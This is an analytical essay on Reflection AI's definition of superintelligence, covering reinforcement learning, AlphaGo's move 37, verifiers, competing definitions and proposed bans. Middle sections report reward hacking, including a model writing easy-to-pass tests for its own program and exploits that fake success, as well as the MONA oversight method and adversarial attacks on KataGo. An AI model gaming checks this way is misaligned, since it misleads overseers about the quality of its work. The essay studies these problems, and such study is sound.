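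These shortcuts did add to what the model could do, but only modestly. Each one does several known steps at once, which the model could have written out instead if it had a higher token limit. In the wholesaler's office, this would be closer to a clerk learning to do three sums in his head than to a clerk inventing the sorting method.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them successfully, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, provided that complete solutions turn up often enough to earn a reward. If it lacks a component skill, it must be taught that skill first. In Qu's experiments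 with three small models, some could carry out every component reliably but still didn't improve, because no complete solution ever appeared in training. Giving them a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills solved the problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) found much the same. After seeing two-part problems, a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve longer ones, but without those examples it did not improve at all.

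Models have done worse on tests that require qualitatively new strategies. *OMEGA* (2025) sorts mathematical problems into categories that resemble Boden's kinds of creativity. Reinforcement learning improved performance on familiar problems, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of solution. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The models coped with variations and could combine skills, but their scores again stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Both tests measure whether a model can immediately apply its training to an unfamiliar problem. AlphaGo would have failed a test like that too, since it could not play Tibetan Go. A system that is allowed to work on the new problem for days, with a verifier, has a much better chance.

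### Whether move 37 was "already in" the model

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives some probability to every possible token, and so to every text up to a given length. In that sense, every base model already contains every answer. The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is therefore interesting only when the base model finds the answer in a realistic number of attempts.

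Move 37 would fail this test for novelty because, by the standard of pass@k, AlphaGo's policy network could already produce it. That network was trained to imitate people, and it gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. In 30,000 samples from the same position, it would have picked the move about three times, with a 95% chance of picking it at least once. AlphaGo needed its search and value network to identify the move as better than the thousands of other strange moves the policy network would have picked.

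The same holds for a language model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts. Its developers can run it 10,000 times and keep any proof that passes a proof checker, but without a checker they would not know which attempt had succeeded. So if there is a good verifier, whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out ones the model already has matters less than it first seems.

Low probability is a bigger obstacle for discoveries that need several unlikely choices in a row. Five choices with a probability of one in 10,000 each have a joint probability of one in 10²⁰, which is too low for sampling to find in practice. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem by building on small discoveries. Once it had learned one unusual move, it could find the next from there. A language model can do the same if the intermediate steps also earn rewards. In Go they often do, since a slightly better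 strategy wins slightly more games, but a partial proof usually earns nothing.

All these experiments are also limited in scale. The largest model that Yue and colleagues studied this way has 32 billion parameters, compared with 501 billion for Reflection's Beam. Leading companies train their models for far longer and have not published comparable tests of them.

### Whether human data sets a ceiling

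David Silver draws a more radical conclusion from AlphaGo than Reflection's founders do. He and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that future agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning predominantly from experience. In *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025), Crouse quotes their claim that what AI can learn from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" in fields such as mathematics and programming. Silver's company is acting on this view. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, it uses "no pre-training, no human data", as AlphaGo Zero did.

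Reflection's founders also regard reinforcement learning as the part of their approach with "basically no ceiling that we know of", as Laskin told Kosner. But they start from a language model because they want its generality.

Researchers at Google DeepMind use the term "abstraction barrier" for a related worry. A system that learns from human writing learns the concepts people already use, and it may struggle to form the new ones that a deeper discovery would require. For example, a physicist with only the concepts of 1850 could have calculated a great deal without arriving at quantum mechanics.

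The results of 2026 refute the simplest version of the ceiling argument, that a system which starts from human text cannot find what no human knew. Language models have found faster algorithms than specialists thought possible and proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Silver can fairly reply that these models also learned by reinforcement, which he counts as experience. The sentence he wrote with Sutton is about how much more can be extracted from human data, and a system could begin with that data and then go beyond it. The results are harder to reconcile with his stronger view that language models are the wrong path.

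These results are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier. People posed nearly all of these problems using concepts that people had invented, and a yes-or-no answer can leave those concepts unchanged. A long proof may contain a new concept that is useful elsewhere, but mathematicians will need time to find out whether any of these proofs do.

Starting without human data is also harder in most computer work than in Go. When two random players meet, one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. An agent that typed at random into an accounting program would never produce a correct set of accounts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that even the arrangement of early training matters. Models that had seen many single replacements, but seldom several in a row, never reliably developed shortcuts. For most computer work, then, human data looks more like the only practical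 way to begin than a limit on how good an agent can become.

### Rewards for work that nobody wins

Go has exact rules, a winner at the end of every game and a simulator that needs very little compute. Laskin recognizes how much this helped, telling Kosner that "in AlphaGo, the reward is clear". Kosner adds that in most real-life situations it is "quite fuzzy". Antonoglou likewise calls the real world messy and unbounded in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, and says that games do not capture all its complexity.

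The slowness of real-world trials is alone a serious obstacle. AlphaGo's self-play network played 1.28 million games in a day. A company that ran 100 marketing campaigns every quarter would need 3,200 years to run as many. The company could test campaigns on simulated customers instead, but the system would then learn what works on them, which might not work on real customers.

A defender of the analogy can point out that much valuable work does have a usable score. Antonoglou notes that MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo, later compressed video for YouTube, where a program can measure file size and picture quality. Genewein and colleagues give a more recent example in which an AI system found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user gain control of a machine. Such a flaw is easy to confirm by testing whether the attack works.

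Developers can also divide a fuzzy task into parts that a program can check. For example, a program can check that the columns in a set of accounts add up and that the cases cited in a legal brief exist. This makes training possible, but it rewards only the parts that developers thought to check, so a brief with real citations and a bad argument would get full marks.

### When the score is not the goal

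Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In Go, unlike in almost all office tasks, the score and the purpose are the same, so any legal strategy that wins is good, however strange it looks.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, and argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. In one breakthrough, the poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017, partly by making far larger bets than top players used at the time. In one exploit, a program playing a video game sought out a drug that made its character hallucinate, so that it appeared to have succeeded at its task. Neither program's makers had expected its strategy, and an observer who saw only a rising score could not have told the breakthrough from the exploit.

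In the experiment with the artificial language, the two grew together. The reward depended only on the answer's format and last letter, so the model could write a false replacement in the middle and still earn the reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same rewards. Training the model to copy every successful answer in full taught it a great many false replacements, while GRPO taught it far fewer.

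Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and succeeds four times. A certain false step appears in one of the four successes and in nine of the 12 failures. Training the model to copy the successes teaches it that step, because one of them contains it. GRPO trains on the failures too, and makes the step less likely because it appears in 75% of the failures and only 25% of the successes.

This is encouraging, but it works only because the false step usually leads to failure. If a trick passes the verifier every time, it appears only in attempts scored as successes, and GRPO reinforces it as strongly as a real discovery. Only a better verifier can fix this. For ordinary computer work, the verifier is often another AI, and the AI judges on the Remote Labor Index greatly overrated the agents.

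### Telling a good method from a bad one

AlphaGo's own developers did not recognise move 37 as a good move. Antonoglou recalls in the interview with Sequoia Capital, "We thought that AlphaGo made an error". They did not have to decide whether the move was good, because the game went on and AlphaGo won. The win was weaker evidence for the move than people assumed, since a win does not show which move led to it.

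Other kinds of work differ in what can settle the matter and how long it takes:

| Work | What settles whether the result is good | How long it takes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | The rules | Until the game ends | The win may not be due to the surprising move |
| A formal proof | A proof checker | Usually seconds to hours | The theorem may be old, or not quite what people meant |
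| A program | A set of tests | Minutes | The tests may miss a case |
| A marketing plan | Sales | Months | Sales may have changed for other reasons |
| A lending policy | Repayments | Years | Nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid |

When good new methods are rare, even a verifier with a small error rate can accept more bad methods than good ones. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 unfamiliar ways of doing a job, of which 20 are improvements. The verifier accepts all 20, but also accepts 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 29% of the 69 accepted methods are improvements. The true share would probably be lower, because a system that trains against the verifier learns to produce methods that the verifier wrongly accepts. A proof checker hardly ever accepts a false proof, which is a large part of why AI discoveries have come so quickly in mathematics.

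Even with a perfect verifier, people can know that a result is right without understanding it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, an author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two editions.

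The committee's rule about videos is meant to ensure that somebody understands the proofs, which is a separate matter from whether they are correct. Reflection admired AlphaGo for expanding human knowledge, and by that standard a correct proof that no human can explain is an unfinished discovery. Whether a human can explain the result would not matter for the automation clause, since a customer can use a program without knowing why it works.

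### Approving each step in advance

If people cannot judge an unfamiliar method by its results, they can restrict a system to methods that make sense to them beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way to do this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. A system can therefore learn to take a step whose only use is to make cheating possible later. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.

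MONA rewards each step separately. An overseer rewards the tests according to how useful they look for the rest of the job, regardless of whether the program later passes them. The model therefore has no reason to write weak tests to make passing easier. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only as far as the overseer can foresee. The method does not prevent cheating within a single step.

This safety means losing good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Move 37 would probably have been among them. An expert approving AlphaGo's moves one by one in 2016 would have seen a shoulder hit on the wrong line and marked it down, as professionals had done with such moves for generations. A better-equipped overseer could run experiments or ask another program to play out the position before judging a move, and it would then approve some moves that puzzled it at first.

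This puts the two clauses of Reflection's definition in tension. Agents trained with MONA would still meet most of the automation clause, because most office work consists of steps that a competent manager can recognise as sensible. They would fall much further short of the discovery clause. A company that wants surprising methods has to reward results it did not foresee, and it then needs a verifier good enough to tell discoveries from tricks.

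### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

After the match with Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's developers built a set of test positions to measure the kind of error that had lost them game four. Antonoglou says they tried several remedies, and the most effective was to use the same method with a bigger network and more self-play. He says that after the move to AlphaZero, they "didn't have any hallucinations anymore".

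Later research suggests that they had not looked in the right places. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program solely to beat KataGo, which had also learned through self-play. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat it.

The attacking program won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, though a decent amateur would have seen it in time. People could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. Self-play had probably left this gap because building such rings helped neither copy of the program, so the network saw very few of them.

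In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng's team trained KataGo against a series of new attackers, each of which had learned to beat the previous version of KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but new attackers still won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of these attackers used another version of the same ring.

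The attacker is a good example of what Reflection hoped for, because it used reinforcement learning with a clear reward to find a strategy that people had not considered and then learned. Its success also shows that an excellent average record can reveal little about rare situations. KataGo had beaten everyone for years despite this weakness, in a game with exact rules and scoring. An agent that handles payments or answers customers will meet people who are looking for such a weakness and can make money from finding it.

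## Cases on which the definitions disagree

The full reading of Reflection's definition requires a superintelligence to do most cognitive work on a computer and also to discover better methods. If any system that did one were certain to do the other, one requirement would be redundant, and the minimal and full readings might cover the same systems.

### Whether automation entails discovery

Someone who thinks the discovery clause is redundant could argue like this:

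1. Research is cognitive work, and people do much of it on computers.
2. A system that does most cognitive work on a computer therefore does research.
3. Research that goes well produces discoveries.
4. Such a system will therefore make discoveries.

The argument fails because a system can do "most" computer work without doing any research. If research makes up 3% of all computer work, a system could do the other 97%, far more than the automation clause requires, while people do all the research. Doing just over half of the work would guarantee some research only if research made up almost half of all computer work, which it plainly doesn't.

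A system could do most of the work of research and leave the discoveries to people. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) divides AI research into loosely connected tasks, none of which requires all-round ability. Somebody still has to come up with ideas worth testing, but that probably takes a small part of most researchers' time.

Drexler also reasons that if people can automate any given set of human tasks, they can automate the tasks of AI research too, and in the limit all of them. This is plausible, but it doesn't rescue the argument, because it concerns what people could build. The automation clause describes a system that does a certain amount of work, and the system's makers might never train it for research.

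A better argument relies on ordinary work rather than research, because workers sometimes improve on the methods they learned. If an office worker comes up with a method that is new to the world once in every 10,000 working years, a system that did the work of 50 million people would produce 5,000 such methods a year. This volume makes some discovery very likely, provided that the system departs from standard practice about as often as people do. It might do so less often, because its owners may prefer agents that keep to approved procedures, and copies of one model probably vary less than 50 million people with different training and habits.

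The system would also have to remember what it found. People learn as they work, but Drexler points out that AI systems need not, since each released version can be fixed software. He imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves problems brilliantly. An office agent like this might find a better way to reconcile accounts on Monday, forget it, and find it again on Tuesday. The method would never spread unless somebody noticed it.

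Genewein and colleagues expect that any tasks that still needed people would become bottlenecks once machines did the rest, which would increase the economic pressure to automate them too. Research would probably be one of those tasks, so Reflection's prediction that its system will make discoveries is reasonable. However, a system could satisfy the automation clause for years before the prediction came true.

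### Whether discovery entails automation

A system can make discoveries without automating work, as the AlphaGo programs did when they found new strategies but did no office work. A defender could reply that the clause covers only discoveries in computer work, and that improving on auditing requires knowing how to audit. This would show only that the system *could* do the work, and a consultant who redesigns a hospital's billing doesn't usually send out the bills. The system might not even be able to do all of the work. For example, it might see that two steps of an audit are redundant and still be unable to deal with a client who withholds documents.

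Neither clause entails the other, then, and a system can satisfy either one alone.

### Six systems and five definitions

The table below applies both readings of Reflection's definition and three other definitions to six real and imaginary systems. The other definitions are Bostrom's from 2014 (far better than people in almost every field), DeepMind's from Genewein and colleagues (better than large groups of experts at virtually all tasks) and David Silver's (able to discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself).

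| System | Reflection, minimal | Reflection, full | Bostrom | DeepMind | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No | No | No | No | No |
| Does 60% of computer work, by known methods only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Solves famous mathematical problems but cannot run an office | No | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Brilliant in every field but only answers questions | No | No | Yes | Probably | No |
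| A million fast copies of an average office worker | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| The leading systems of late 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

No system in the table clearly satisfies both Reflection's definition and either Bostrom's or DeepMind's. The systems that do the most work are not much cleverer than people. One system is cleverer than the rest, but it does no work on its own.

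AlphaGo does not meet any of the definitions, including the one it inspired, so it is not an example of what Reflection set out to build. The company called it a *narrow* superintelligent system and used it in the definition only to illustrate discovery.

The system that uses only known methods is the one case on which Reflection's two readings give opposite answers. Such a system could plausibly become widespread, since agents could take over much office work by getting cheaper without getting cleverer. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization". They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Today's agents make too many mistakes to do 60% of computer work, but agents that were only somewhat more reliable and far cheaper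 might manage it using only known methods.

Only under Silver's definition is it doubtful that the mathematical system qualifies. A proof of an old conjecture is not a new form of science, but a long proof might contain the beginnings of a new branch of mathematics. Silver would presumably also object that people had chosen the problem. His company's stated aims are even more demanding. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his plan for an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, describes a system that learns everything from its own experience, including elementary motor skills. If Silver considers continual learning part of superintelligence, and not just a way to build it, then any system that stopped learning when its developers released it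 would fail his test, however able it was.

In writing on AI, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. The oracle in the table gives better answers than any expert or group of experts in every field, and does nothing between questions. Bostrom's definition includes it because he required superior intellect and said nothing about independence. DeepMind's definition probably includes it too, since its test gives the experts a single problem to solve, and an oracle can give a solution. It is less clear whether an oracle would qualify on tasks that do not end in an answer, such as running a company for ten years.

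The word "autonomous" in Reflection's definition excludes the oracle, but the boundary is not sharp. A customer could attach a month of receipts and ask, "What should our accounts look like?", and the oracle would reply with the finished accounts. If most office work could be put as questions like this, the oracle would be doing nearly all of it. It would still be excluded, because somebody would have to ask each question, gather the receipts and act on the reply. But an engineer could probably make it qualify in an afternoon by writing a program that asked the questions.

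### A million average workers

The copies of an average office worker are the hardest case to judge. Suppose a million copies each work 100 times as fast as a person and never stop. They work 168 hours a week instead of the normal 40, so they do as much work as 420 million people.

An average office worker cannot do most jobs, but copies of that worker can train for different ones. Five years of full-time study is 10,400 hours, which a copy could complete in a little over four days. Only one copy would need to study each profession, because its owners could then duplicate it with its memories. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of copying among the advantages of digital systems over people. Some professions would remain beyond an average mind however long it studied, but the rest probably make up most computer work. The copies would then satisfy the automation clause even though none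 was better at its job than a competent person.

They would probably also satisfy the discovery clause. If they found one new method per 10,000 working years, they would find 42,000 a year. The real number would be lower, because they all started with the same mind and would tend to overlook the same things, but it is unlikely to be zero. A discovery clause with no minimum for importance therefore doesn't guarantee superior intelligence, since a large enough crowd of ordinary workers can meet it.

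The copies don't fit Bostrom's forms of superintelligence well. His speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, several orders of magnitude faster. The copies can do only what an average worker can, and they are only two orders of magnitude faster. His collective superintelligence must far outperform any existing cognitive system, and the copies may not, because the world already has hundreds of millions of office workers. The copies would coordinate better than those workers, so the table entry is "Doubtful" rather than "No".

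DeepMind's definition allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. To qualify, the copies would have to do more in about a year than 30,000 experts could in ten. They could put in 420 million years of average work, or 1,400 years for every year of expert work. That would be plenty for checking a billion documents, but it might not help at all with a problem that needs an idea no average person would have. DeepMind's test covers virtually all tasks, so the copies would probably fail it.

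### The leading systems of late 2026

Real systems now resemble the imaginary mathematician. They have proved famous theorems and found new algorithms, but they failed most freelance projects in July and did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees in November. They therefore satisfy the discovery clause, at least in mathematics and computer science, but not the automation clause.

Some people in the industry would dispute this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's Astra model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he meant AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, Astra would presumably satisfy the easier automation clause too. But GPT-6 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in October. Brockman's claim is easier to defend if he was using a looser definition of AGI.

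### The case for joining the clauses, and against it

Each clause on its own covers systems that few people would call superintelligent. The automation clause covers a system that is no better than an ordinary employee at anything, and the discovery clause covers a program that can only play Go.

The best reason for requiring both is that each makes the other more powerful. People adopt better methods slowly, through manuals, courses and imitation. Go professionals, for example, were still experimenting with AlphaGo's ideas more than a year after the match. If the system that finds a better method also does most of the work, it can adopt the method everywhere at once. If it does the work of 50 million people, a method that saves one minute of each person's daily work saves more than 800,000 hours a day. Such a system would change the world faster than two separate systems, one that only made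 discoveries and one that only did routine work.

The two clauses are also easier to test than DeepMind's definition, since nobody can assemble the tens of thousands of experts it refers to. People can check whether a system's work is acceptable and, with more difficulty, whether its methods are new.

A company could satisfy both clauses without building anything more intelligent. It could combine a competent office agent with AlphaGo Zero and sell them as one system. That system would do most computer work and discover new Go strategies, so the full reading would count it as a superintelligence, even though neither part is one on its own. Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions would exclude it because it would surpass people only at Go.

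Reflection could answer that "better ways of doing things" means better ways of doing the work in the first clause. That reading would require discoveries across most kinds of computer work, which would exclude the bundle, and it is probably closer to what the founders meant. It would still require less than the older definitions. A system could make one brilliant discovery in every profession and otherwise do ordinary work, as an accountant may over her career. Bostrom's definition would also require it to be far better than people at the ordinary work.

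On this point the older definitions are closer to the plain meaning of "super". They also suit anyone worried about a machine that could outwit everybody, because a system can do a great deal of office work without having that ability. Reflection's definition is more useful to somebody planning for the labour market, who needs to know how much work machines will take over, however intelligent those machines are.

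### When a ban would take effect

Suppose a law says that nobody may deploy a superintelligence. The date on which it begins to matter depends almost entirely on the definition.

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a permanent ban on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios. The bill that Sanders and Casar later published covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". If Brockman was right about Astra, such a law would have made it illegal on the day of its release. A ban that used DeepMind's definition would not have affected Astra.

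Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would also outlaw any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call mentions others, such as the capacity to deceive humans.

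Reason argues that this already covers today's leading models, because the sponsors said in a press release that such models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate from METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. The article concedes that whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is disputable, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

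This is a fair reading of the text. A court could take "automate" to mean automating the whole process, which OpenAI has not done, since people there still set the priorities. But the sponsors' press release would make that defence harder to sustain, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A cautious company would probably treat the ban as already applying to it.

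The campaign behind the *Statement on Superintelligence* has set two different thresholds. The statement, which more than 71,000 people have signed, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The campaign's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", by any margin. A system that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence according to the press release but not according to the statement. Some signatories may therefore have agreed to a ban that would start years earlier than others expected.

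| Definition used in the ban | What would have to happen before it applied |
|---|---|
| Trump's executive order, which covers all AI | Nothing: it would apply to spam filters |
| Sanders and Casar, precursor characteristics | Arguably nothing |
| Sanders and Casar, main performance test | Arguably nothing, if "human" means an average adult |
| Reflection, minimal reading | One autonomous system does most computer work acceptably |
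| Reflection, full reading | The same, and the system also finds new and better methods |
| Hardin | One system beats the best person at most cognitive tasks |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | One system clearly beats the best person at nearly all of them |
| Genewein and colleagues | One system outperforms tens of thousands of experts at virtually any task, about ten times faster |

The two readings of Reflection's definition would probably give the same date. Leading systems began to find new methods before they could do most computer work, so if those same systems go on to do that work, they will satisfy both clauses as soon as they satisfy the automation clause. The dates would differ only if a cheap, conventional system that discovered nothing took over the computer work.

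A ban on *developing* superintelligence is harder to time than a ban on deploying it, because a company can test a model only after training it. Precursor characteristics are an attempt to solve this problem by stopping work earlier. In November Representative Greg Casar suggested going further in that direction with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a bill could avoid the word "superintelligence", but it would need to define "recursive self-improvement". According to Reason, the bill that Casar has already introduced uses that phrase once and never defines it.
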